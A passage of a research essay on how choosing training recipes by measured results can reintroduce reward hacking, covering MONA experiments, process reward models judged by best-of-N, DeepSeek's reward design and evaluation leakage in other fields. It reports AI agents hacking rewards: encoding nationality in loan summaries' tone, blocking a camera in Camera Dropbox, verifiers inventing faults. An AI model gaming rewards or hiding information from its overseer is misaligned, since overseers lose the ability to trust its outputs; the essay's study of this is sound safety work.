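Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always find a hack, even when one would increase reward. Farquhar and colleagues tried an auction in which two agents could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The agents briefly tried to coordinate, for example by encoding their price limits in their opening bids, but then returned to competitive bidding.

### Which recipe a developer would keep

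In both the loan and the test-writing experiments, a developer who compared these two recipes by measured reward would choose the one that hacks. In the test-writing experiment, a developer who compared the same models on the held-out tests would choose MONA instead.

Testing on new loan applications generated in the same way would not help, because nationality would still predict every label and the ordinary models would still score higher. A developer would need a test like the nationality swap, where an agent that decided purely by nationality would average 1 on the original applications and −1 on the swapped ones. But to think of this test, the developer must already suspect that nationality is the problem, and MONA is intended for hacks that nobody suspects.

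Choosing between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning is the most drastic selection in these experiments, because it replaces one kind of training with another. Choosing among several MONA recipes by measured reward would be milder. In the loan task, a MONA model could score reliably above 0.4 only by using nationality, so a careful developer would investigate such a score. Developers could rarely make this check in real tasks, where the limit on how well an honest system can do is usually unknown.

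Farquhar and colleagues did not test this milder selection, and they did not tune their hyperparameters "to a specific quantity". Their results are therefore evidence about MONA when the choice of recipe adds little outcome pressure. They don't show what would happen if a developer searched hundreds of MONA recipes for the highest score.

### How far ahead the training looks

MONA has a setting called the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps whose real rewards count towards an action. Standard MONA sets it to one. With a longer horizon M, training counts rewards over the next M steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. If M covers the whole task, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

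The researchers tested this setting in Camera Dropbox, the small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step costs 0.01. The attempt ends when a camera sees a box go in, or after 50 steps. An agent can therefore block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The step costs total at most half a point, so this hack always has a higher measured reward than the intended solution. The researchers also kept a corrected score, which adds a point for the first box and subtracts one for the second, so the intended solution scores higher than the hack.

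With accurate approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour, while longer horizons led to more hacking. When the approval was noisy, agents with short horizons often failed to push any box in, and somewhat longer horizons helped. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the hack. This range of horizons was wider when an agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera.

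A developer who kept raising the horizon as long as measured reward improved would go past this safe range, while one who used the corrected score would stop inside it. In the published results for a version with neural networks, which Heath re-examined, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases and MONA, at the other end of the scale, in none.

Trying several horizons doesn't always lead a developer to choose a longer one. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91, and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The shorter horizon does better here because the path that looks best immediately happens to be the best in the long run. The researchers still expect longer horizons, in most cases, to produce more capable systems with more opportunities for multi-step hacking.

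The size of a step is a similar setting. If a developer lets an agent write a whole program before the overseer judges it, instead of one function at a time, a hack that used to take several steps may fit into one, where MONA does not prevent it. Larger steps give the agent more freedom and might well improve benchmark results, so a developer who chooses by those results may weaken the protection without changing the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm.

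### Six ways to build approval

The developer also has to decide where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, listed here roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do so | The agent can't use plans that the overseer could not carry out |
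| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may be wrong or misled about a single step |
| The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward obtained | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
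| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result | A perfect simulator gives much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent finishes the real task, and approval is calculated from the final reward | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main loan and test-writing experiments used the overseer's prediction of an action's usefulness. A prediction market could already cause problems in the loan task, because traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer might then approve the summary without knowing why it is good.

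The researchers tested an option close to the fourth in the table. They gave each loan summary to a separate copy of the model with frozen weights, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent's later self played no role in the approval, so the agent could no longer coordinate with it. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy instead. Its summaries again conveyed nationality through their tone, and swapping the applicants' nationalities showed that this caused the decisions.

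In this experiment, approval depended directly on outcomes, and every summary received a reward based on a real decision. The experiment shows that a one-step horizon gives little protection once approval depends on results, so choosing the source of approval by results is risky. It is not evidence that a developer's choice among recipes has the same effect as putting outcomes directly into the approval.

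Farquhar and colleagues expect approval that depends more on outcomes to be less safe but to produce higher measured rewards, at least if the training works perfectly. A developer who tried all six options and chose by measured reward would therefore tend to pick one near the bottom of the table. Each move down the table might look like a small technical improvement, and the developer could still call the method MONA until the last move.

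### Tuning the overseer to predict results

A developer can bring outcomes into approval without showing any to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, a MONA agent will learn an optimal policy. Looking only one step ahead therefore need not make an agent perform worse. But "optimal" means best by the measured reward, so if that reward has a flaw, the optimal policy may exploit it.

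In Camera Dropbox, the researchers avoided this by calculating approval from a policy that was optimal for the corrected score. Suppose a developer instead tried many overseer prompts and kept the one whose approvals best predicted measured reward. A perfect overseer by that standard would value blocking the camera at nearly 2 points and pushing a box straight into the hole at nearly 1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would then block the camera. The theorem about incentives would still hold, since the agent would maximize only its immediate reward and approval, but the hack would now receive more approval.

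This route requires an overseer that can recognize what leads to a high score. A person who judged each step by whether it made sense would probably ask why the agent was moving a box in front of the camera. An AI overseer selected for accurate forecasts has less reason to object. Developers still need to check approvals against results, but it is dangerous to treat every improvement in prediction as an improvement in judgement without looking at which actions the new overseer approves.

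Developers may have a strong reason to make such changes, because safe versions of MONA can perform badly. Google DeepMind's safety research paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that myopic training reduces performance and that a highly capable agent could still exploit approval. Agents seldom behaved as intended under Heath's learned overseer, even in the best run. The overseer's approval was one simple model's estimate of the chance of the intended behaviour minus another's estimate of the chance of a hack.

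Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might have made them more competent, or might have led them to hack, since an agent that fails at almost everything has few opportunities to do so. A developer would want to improve such poor performance, and could train for longer, collect better examples for the overseer, lengthen the horizon or use more outcome information in the approval. Heath has not yet tested the two options in which somebody completes the task in a simulator, so it is unclear how much performance or hacking they would add in this environment.

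## What happened when process reward models were judged by final answers

Much process-supervised training uses a process reward model (PRM) to score reasoning steps, and developers usually choose between PRMs by counting correct final answers. Their published comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether choosing this way can produce PRMs that reward outcomes instead of steps.

### Best-of-N as the standard test

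Lightman and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 when they ran best-of-N on a sample of MATH benchmark problems and counted how often each reward model picked a solution with the correct answer. Their process reward model (PRM) did so on 78% of the problems, more often than the outcome reward model (ORM). According to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

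OpenAI also saw this as good news for safety. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, and developers under pressure to release their most capable model may be unwilling to accept this loss, known as an "alignment tax". In maths, process supervision seemed to improve performance (a negative alignment tax), so developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it. But the same reasoning would count against process supervision in any field where outcome training scored higher.

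Later researchers also tested reward models with best-of-N selection. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had their reward models choose among 256 solutions per problem. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) used best-of-N because previous research had done so, and *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) preferred it because it avoids the complications of reinforcement learning.

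### Step labels derived from later outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with Monte Carlo labels, which estimate a step's quality by random sampling. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured this as follows:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution N times from there.
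3. Check each final answer against the known correct one.

The label can then take either of two forms:

soft label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step. They mostly intended to use hard labels because these were simpler to train on.

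Nobody judges whether the step is sound. In the face-mask problem, the step that mentions "2 days in a day" already ends in 12, so almost any continuation will give 12 as the answer and the step will get a label of 1. Correct steps can also be mislabeled. If a problem is so hard that the completer reaches the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations will fail and the step will get a label of 0.

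A PRM trained on these labels learns to forecast success, so its scores resemble MONA's approval when that is calculated from later rewards.

The method worked well when judged by final answers. When a 67-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the Math-Shepherd PRM picked a correct one for 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM. Reinforcement learning with the PRM raised a smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark, from 77.9% to 84.1%, while an ORM raised it to 81.8%. These results show that Monte Carlo labels help get answers right, but don't measure whether the PRM can tell a good step from a bad one.

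### The Qwen team's comparison

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well process reward models (PRMs) choose answers and find wrong steps. The team, which worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, first used the usual method and trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. These PRMs chose answers no better than a simple majority vote, and they were much worse at finding wrong steps than a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had published.

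The team then compared several sources of labels. For each PRM, they measured best-of-8 accuracy on seven benchmarks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the solutions. They also used ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that every step is correct. Its score is

F1 = 2·e·c / (e + c)

Here e is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and c is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A PRM that accepted everything would have a c of 100% but an e of 0%, so its F1 would be 0.

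| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Average best-of-8 accuracy | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The last three rows rank in opposite order on ProcessBench and best-of-8. A developer who chose by best-of-8 would keep the Monte Carlo labels rather than the human labels, gaining 1 point in accuracy but getting a PRM that scored 16 points lower at finding errors.

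The damage depended on how hard the problems were. On GSM8K solutions, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels had the best ProcessBench score of the four, at 74.0%. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 19.8%, compared with 44.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. The human labels covered only MATH problems, so the PRM trained on them had learned something about steps that carried over to harder problems.

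### Why the two tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct final answers and found that many contained wrong steps, especially on harder problems. Best-of-N gives these solutions full credit. Suppose the eight candidates for the mask problem include the solution that reaches the correct answer, 12, despite a nonsensical step, and a clearly written one that reaches 18 because of a small slip. A PRM that detects the nonsensical step but misses the slip may choose 18 and be marked wrong, while a PRM that misses both errors may choose 12 and be marked correct.

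ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the correct answer through a wrong step. The team trained the same Qwen model once on human labels and once on Math-Shepherd's labels. On average across the four problem sets, the version trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of these solutions, and the other version found it in 3.8%. Their best-of-8 accuracies differed by only 0.6 points (64.9% and 64.3%), despite the tenfold difference in finding these errors, the ability that process supervision relies on.

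A comparison with an ORM gave a similar picture:

| Reward model (72 billion parameters) | Best-of-8, solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model | Best-of-8, solutions by a 72-billion-parameter model | Best-of-64, six benchmarks | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's ORM | 68.9% | 70.8% | 60.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen's best PRM | 69.3% | 70.7% | 59.2% | 78.3% |

The researchers tested the ORM on ProcessBench by having it score each step as a separate case, which its developers had not trained it to do, so its low score there is unsurprising. The best-of-N results are more important. They give a developer almost no reason to prefer the PRM, and the ORM scores slightly higher in two of the three settings.

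The team also looked at the scores that public PRMs gave to individual steps. When a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest one, the lowest-scoring step largely determines which solution is selected. For four public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses. The proportion was much smaller for the team's own PRMs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimizing PRMs only for best-of-N has made them behave more like ORMs, which they call a "process-to-outcome shift".

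### Whether choosing by best-of-N caused the shift

The evidence for the shift is better than the evidence for its cause. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and more than two-thirds of the gap between Qwen's Monte Carlo labels and the human labels comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math. On OlympiadBench, the human labels were slightly ahead. Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels did worst on both tests, so best-of-8 does not favour Monte Carlo labels in general. The human-labelled solutions also came from a different dataset. Qwen's Monte Carlo labels and the language model's judgements covered the same 860,000 solutions, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison, and their best-of-8 gap is only 0.6 points.

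The labels could also have caused the shift without any selection. The Monte Carlo label for the final step records only whether the answer is correct, because there is nothing left to complete. A PRM that learns these labels well should give the final step a low score whenever the answer is wrong, even if its developers have never run a best-of-N test. Of the four PRMs, Math-Shepherd's learned from such labels, and the two versions of EurusPRM derive their step scores from an ORM.

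Zhang and colleagues compared finished PRMs that differed in their data, base models and training methods, and they had no record of how other developers had chosen their PRMs. A proper test would instead train many PRMs on the same kind of labels, choose one by best-of-N and another by step accuracy, and compare how they judge steps.

Their results allow a rough check of which PRM best-of-N would have selected. Of the eleven PRMs in the main comparison, the team's own 72-billion-parameter model came first on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench, and its 7-billion-parameter model came second on both. A developer choosing by best-of-8 would therefore have picked the PRM that was best at finding errors. Without these two models, the PRM trained on human labels and the public RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B tie for first on best-of-8 at 64.9%, but they score 56.5% and 26.6% on ProcessBench, respectively.

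Best-of-N therefore seems to be insensitive to the quality of step judgements more often than it selects against it. That can still cause a shift, because Monte Carlo labels cost much less than human ones, and developers will tend to choose the cheaper labels if the usual test can't detect what is lost.

Outcomes can also enter through the rule for combining step scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers using a PRM for best-of-N should count only its score for the last step if it was trained on Monte Carlo labels, though they acknowledge that this departs from the purpose of a PRM. Their detailed results don't consistently support this. For three public PRMs trained this way, counting only the last score gave averages between 63.1% and 64.1%, and each did slightly better under another rule.

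### A more controlled comparison

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, held the model fixed and varied the labels. Their PRM estimates the probability p that the reasoning so far contains no uncorrected error. For each step t it predicts a "break" probability α, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a "repair" probability β, that it corrects an earlier one. The estimate then changes as follows:

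pₜ = pₜ₋₁·(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)·βₜ

If p is 0.9 before a step with a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.5, it becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 after the step. Step labels train p after each labelled step. An outcome label directly trains only the last value of p, but the training algorithm passes part of this signal back to the predictions for earlier steps.

| Labels used | Best-of-N | Beam search | Policy after reinforcement learning | ProcessBench F1 |
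|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 61.6% | 56.2% |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 65.8% |

Outcome labels did better than step labels in every column that measures final answers. The gap was largest, at almost 10 points, in beam search, where the PRM ranks unfinished solutions and the policy continues only the best few. Step labels did better by 2 points on ProcessBench, the only column that doesn't measure final answers.

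The conflict was sharper with simpler reward models. A model that used the final result as the label for every step scored 73.9% on best-of-N, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels. But on ProcessBench it scored only 37.6%, while the ordinary PRM scored 56.6%.

This is better evidence than the Qwen comparison that choosing by final answers will lead a developer who can afford only one kind of label to pick outcome labels. But a developer who could afford both would keep both, whichever test they used. Adding outcome labels to step labels raised the ProcessBench score by 7.5 points, so outcome labels don't necessarily make an overseer worse at judging steps.

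The experiment provides only limited evidence about the effect of label type. The mixed training used three outcome examples for every step-labelled one, so the advantage of outcome labels may partly reflect their number. Filters had also removed many doubtful cases from the outcome data, including some correct answers with bad reasoning, so unfiltered outcome labels might do more harm.

### Judging steps as well as answers

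Zhang and colleagues recommend testing PRMs on individual steps as well as by best-of-N. They also filtered their training data, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo method and a language model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. PRMs trained on this smaller set did far better on ProcessBench than those trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as those trained on all the judge's labels. Their best-of-8 results hardly differed, so a developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have seen little reason to filter the data.

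The team's two released PRMs were trained on the filtered labels. They were the only PRMs in the main comparison to choose answers better than a majority vote, and the smaller one scored 73.5% on ProcessBench. A PRM can therefore be better at both judging steps and choosing answers.

The two tests also gave matching results for some recipe choices. The team tried seven thresholds for how many of the eight continuations must succeed before a step counts as correct. Scores on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench fell as the threshold rose, which favoured counting a step as correct if even one continuation succeeded.

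Choosing a PRM by its ProcessBench score is still selection by a measured result, but the score measures how well the PRM judges steps, which is what process supervision depends on. Developers who also use best-of-N need a rule for when the two tests favor different PRMs. They can prevent the worst losses in step accuracy by setting a minimum for it and then choosing by best-of-N. If they average the two scores instead, a PRM that judges steps worse can still be chosen if its best-of-N score is high enough.

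Step-level tests have since become common. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares its PRMs with others on ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* (2026) tests verifiers on written proofs and counts a proof as correctly judged only if the verifier labels every step correctly. It also tests whether training a model only on final answers to maths problems teaches it to check proofs. During training, a verifier gets no reward, even for a correct verdict, if that verdict contradicts its own step labels. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) examines how step scores combine into a single score and lists further step-level benchmarks, including one for AI agents that use tools.

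However, researchers can present a PRM mainly by its effect on final answers. In their abstract, Gan and colleagues report that their method beat Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM by 5.6 points in beam search and 2.1 points in reinforcement learning. In their full ProcessBench results, which are in an appendix, Qwen's PRM is ahead by 70.5% to 65.8%. Qwen's PRM was trained on many more step labels, so its lead doesn't mean that its design is better. But a developer who looked only at the gains in the abstract would choose the PRM that is worse at finding errors.

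### DeepSeek's decision to abandon PRMs

A poorly chosen PRM still gives rewards for steps. A developer can also compare process supervision with outcome supervision and drop the former. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this while developing its reasoning model R1, and describes the failed attempt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
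- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- Policies learn to exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the training.

DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, but judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were too small to justify the extra computing. It therefore used no learned reward model, whether process or outcome, for reasoning tasks. Instead, a program checked whether maths answers were correct and whether code passed its tests, and a small additional rule rewarded the right format.

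Results influenced these decisions. DeepSeek's main validation set was AIME, a maths competition with numerical answers, and it gave up on smaller base models because reinforcement learning did not improve their AIME scores. But its account of the PRMs gives no scores, and only its last reason for dropping them, that their advantages were too small for the extra computation, compares results. The other reasons concern how PRMs work. DeepSeek notes that its failure does not prove that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

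Later results from Gan and colleagues suggest that a developer could reach the same decision from scores alone. They trained a policy with answer checking and used a PRM only on problems where all of the policy's attempts failed. With an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels, average accuracy was 59.0%, slightly below the untrained policy's 59.2%. Answer checking without any PRM reached 63.0%. Their own PRM, trained on both kinds of label, reached 65.4%, so the result depends on the quality of the PRM.

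Choosing between recipes has much larger consequences than choosing the wrong PRM, because it determines what a whole training run rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was rewarded only for its answers and their format, and its accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek's case is weaker evidence of danger. Maths answers are difficult to fake, and DeepSeek avoided process reward models partly because the model being trained could hack them. For general questions, which have no simple check, DeepSeek used learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model also scored the reasoning. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use might lead to reward hacking.

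DeepSeek did not always choose the highest-scoring recipe either. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for R1 the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. It applied to the reasoning itself but did not measure whether the reasoning was sound.

### The return to checking proofs

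Ten months later, DeepSeek was rewarding models for their reasoning again. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that training on final answers had brought language models close to the maximum score in competitions such as AIME, but the models still often wrote invalid proofs. Many proof problems have no numerical answer to check, so the final-answer reward could not be applied.

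The team trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal one. The training data were proofs that mathematicians had scored by the same rules. A second model, the generator, then learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly, and it also had to review its own proofs. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the generator's reward and the quality of the review made up 24%, so the generator received more reward for admitting an error than for denying it.

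The verifier provides only partial process supervision. It judges the reasoning without considering the outcome, but it gives the whole proof one score rather than scoring each step. Because the proof is also the result people want, a developer who chooses recipes by results here is choosing for sound reasoning, to the extent that the graders notice mistakes. Mathematicians checked the competition proofs, and the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. For some other tests, the team relied on its own verifier, which could miss the same mistakes as the generator it had been used to train.

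The verifier had a similar problem to PRMs. At first its reward depended only on the format and on how close its score was to the mathematicians' score, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward. The checking model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so a developer who compared the two verifiers by accuracy alone would have had no reason to prefer the one that found real faults.

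## Evidence from methods meant to work without labels or trial runs

In other areas of machine learning, some methods are meant to work without expensive data, such as labelled examples or results from real-world trials. Developers have often used such data anyway to choose prompts, hyperparameters or checkpoints. Researchers have measured how much of the published performance depended on this by repeating the choice without the data.

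### Few-shot prompting

A few-shot method is meant to learn a task from a handful of examples. For example, a user can put five solved examples in a large language model's prompt and ask for the next answer, without changing any weights. Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and researchers used to choose the wording by testing candidates on many more labelled examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested what happens when a developer has only those five examples for choosing the prompt too.

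They used nine models, from 82 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and 41 types of factual question, such as completing "The birthplace of Dante was". Each type had about 12 candidate prompts. They chose among these in two standard ways:

- Cross-validation hides one of the five examples, shows the model the other four, and measures how much probability the model gives to the hidden answer. It does this for each example in turn.
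- Minimum description length shows the examples one after another and measures how well the model predicts each answer from the examples before it.

Both methods chose prompts that were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases it reduced accuracy by around 13%. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more compute consistently helped.

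Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test questions, so part of the gap is probably luck. But the gap also appeared when they chose hyperparameters for ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. ADAPET trains a model on 32 examples. Its developers had used extra labels to decide when to stop training and how many words to hide from the model during training. Perez and colleagues compared 16 combinations of these two settings:

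| Choice of settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst combination for each task | 69.4 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Minimum description length on the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Average over all combinations | 73.9 |
| Best combination for each task, found with extra labels | 77.2 |

Choosing among 16 combinations adds at most 4 bits per task, but here it raised the score by 3.3 points over a random choice. It also changed how ADAPET ranked against two older methods. ADAPET's published score was 77.3, ahead of their 76.8 and 74.1, but with settings chosen from the 32 examples alone, it fell behind both. This comparison may be unfair to ADAPET, because Perez and colleagues doubt that the older methods were designed without extra labels either.

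They found a larger leak in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. CLIP was known for classifying the images in ImageNet, a labelled collection, without training on its labels. But its published code showed that the developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts raised accuracy by 5%.

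### Weak supervision

Weak supervision replaces human labels with error-prone labels that are easier to produce. For example, a rule might label every film review that contains the word "terrible" as negative. A model trained on these labels can become more accurate than the rules that produced them, because it also learns patterns the rules miss.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, pointed out that leading methods of this kind also relied on correct labels, often thousands of them, to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. They tested five methods on eight datasets and measured each model's gain over the weak labels:

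gain = (model's score − weak labels' score) / weak labels' score

All five methods showed a clear gain when the researchers used correct labels to choose the settings. When they used weak labels instead, the gain almost disappeared, and the chosen models were no better than models with random settings. Two of the five methods also need correct labels inside the training algorithm, to reweight or correct the weak ones, so the evidence about choosing settings comes from the other three.

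Much of the effect probably comes from choosing the checkpoint. Early in training, a pretrained language model tends to learn general patterns, and its predictions match the correct labels better than the weak ones. Later it starts to copy the rules' mistakes. The developer can use correct labels to see when to stop, but not weak labels, because a model that copies the mistakes scores better on the weak labels.

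Training a model directly on the correct labels, which the other methods had used only for validation, worked better than those methods in almost every case when the full validation sets were used. With smaller sets, it usually needed 10 to 20 labels per category to overtake COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods. On one harder task, finding names in text, it needed 400 labelled sentences, still only 0.3% as many as COSINE's weakly labelled ones. COSINE did better with fewer than five correct labels per category.

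In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) disputed how general this result is. They reproduced it on the existing datasets, then built harder ones. Direct training needed more than 1,000 correct labels to match weak supervision at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. That is only about 13 labels per category, so the difference from Zhu and colleagues' figure is smaller than it looks. On a set of contract clauses, direct training had still not caught up after using all 200 available labels.

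The reply shows that weak labels can be valuable, but it doesn't show that they are enough, because its weakly supervised models still used correct labels to decide when to stop training, and the best ones also trained on them at the end. The people who wrote the labelling rules had also looked at correctly labelled examples (250 for product reviews). Similarly, in process supervision, a developer who reads solved problems before writing an overseer's prompt brings in some information about results before training starts.

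### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions and rewards instead of letting it practise in the environment, because experiments with a real robot or power grid may be slow or dangerous. But many researchers trained dozens of policies with different hyperparameters, ran them all in the environment and reported the best.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how well each algorithm would do if a developer could try only B policies:

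expected result = E[max(V₁, …, V_B)]

Here V₁ to V_B are the scores of B policies picked at random from those trained. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, illustrates the calculation. The published averages imply that its three policies on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. A developer who tries one policy can expect the mean, 1,794. Trying two gives a two-in-three chance of including the best policy, which raises the expected top score to 2,057. Trying all three guarantees finding the best policy, which scored about 2,179.

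| Algorithm | Policies trained | 1 tried | 3 tried | 8 tried | 30 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | – |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | – |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | – |

CQL is far ahead of behavioural cloning when only the best scores are compared, but slightly behind when a developer can try no more than three policies. CQL's expected score rises by 60% between one trial and 30, although none of its policies learned from those trials. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses as the number of trials grows.

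The rankings for other simulated robots also depended on the number of trials. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran their own experiments on share trading, energy management and industrial control, testing the same number of settings for each algorithm. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when few trials were allowed. They also tested ways of choosing policies from the recorded data alone. None was best everywhere, and picking at random was sometimes just as good.

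*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods often relied on extensive trials that their papers did not document. Some papers also changed the range of hyperparameters from task to task, in effect proposing a new method for each one. Jackson and colleagues fixed one range per algorithm and counted every trial run. No algorithm did consistently well across nine datasets. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment did badly on everything except simulated walking and running, the only kind of task their developers had originally tested them on.

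They also found that a few extra trials can make the choice worse. On Hopper, some policies had a lower average score than their rivals but a higher best score. A developer who has seen one run of each policy may pick one of these "distractor policies" because it happened to have a good run. With more runs, the averages become clear and the problem goes away.

### When the permitted information is enough

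Developers can sometimes choose well without the forbidden signal. In positive-unlabelled learning, a model has some examples that belong to a category and many unlabelled ones, but no confirmed examples from outside it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, noticed that many such methods had used confirmed negatives to choose settings. They tested a substitute that needs none, based on this identity:

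accuracy + π = 2π·a + u

Here π is the share of all cases that belong to the category, a is the share of known members that the model recognizes, and u is the share of unlabelled cases that it rejects. A developer who knows π can calculate the right-hand side from permitted data. Because π is the same for every model, the model with the highest total should be the most accurate.

On one set of images, all methods but one lost less than 3 points of accuracy when the researchers switched to this measure. Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% to 50.2%, about what a model would score by putting every image in the category. For most methods, the measure is therefore a good substitute, though a developer still has to know or estimate π, which is itself information about the labels.

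Work on other cheap labels has had mixed results. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, found that labels from crowd workers were good enough for choosing hyperparameters, despite their errors. Different workers may make different mistakes, whereas a fixed rule makes the same mistake in the training and validation data. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) warns that tuning on held-out labels makes methods look better than they are. It instead uses seven measures calculated on unlabelled data, because earlier research had found no single measure reliable.

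### Language models that reward themselves

The closest current parallel to process supervision is reinforcement learning in which a language model generates its own reward without access to the correct answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 17,000 maths problems and rewarded each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. At first this worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The same happened with four other rewards based on the model's confidence, and under nearly all the hyperparameters they tried. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) notes that in extreme cases the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

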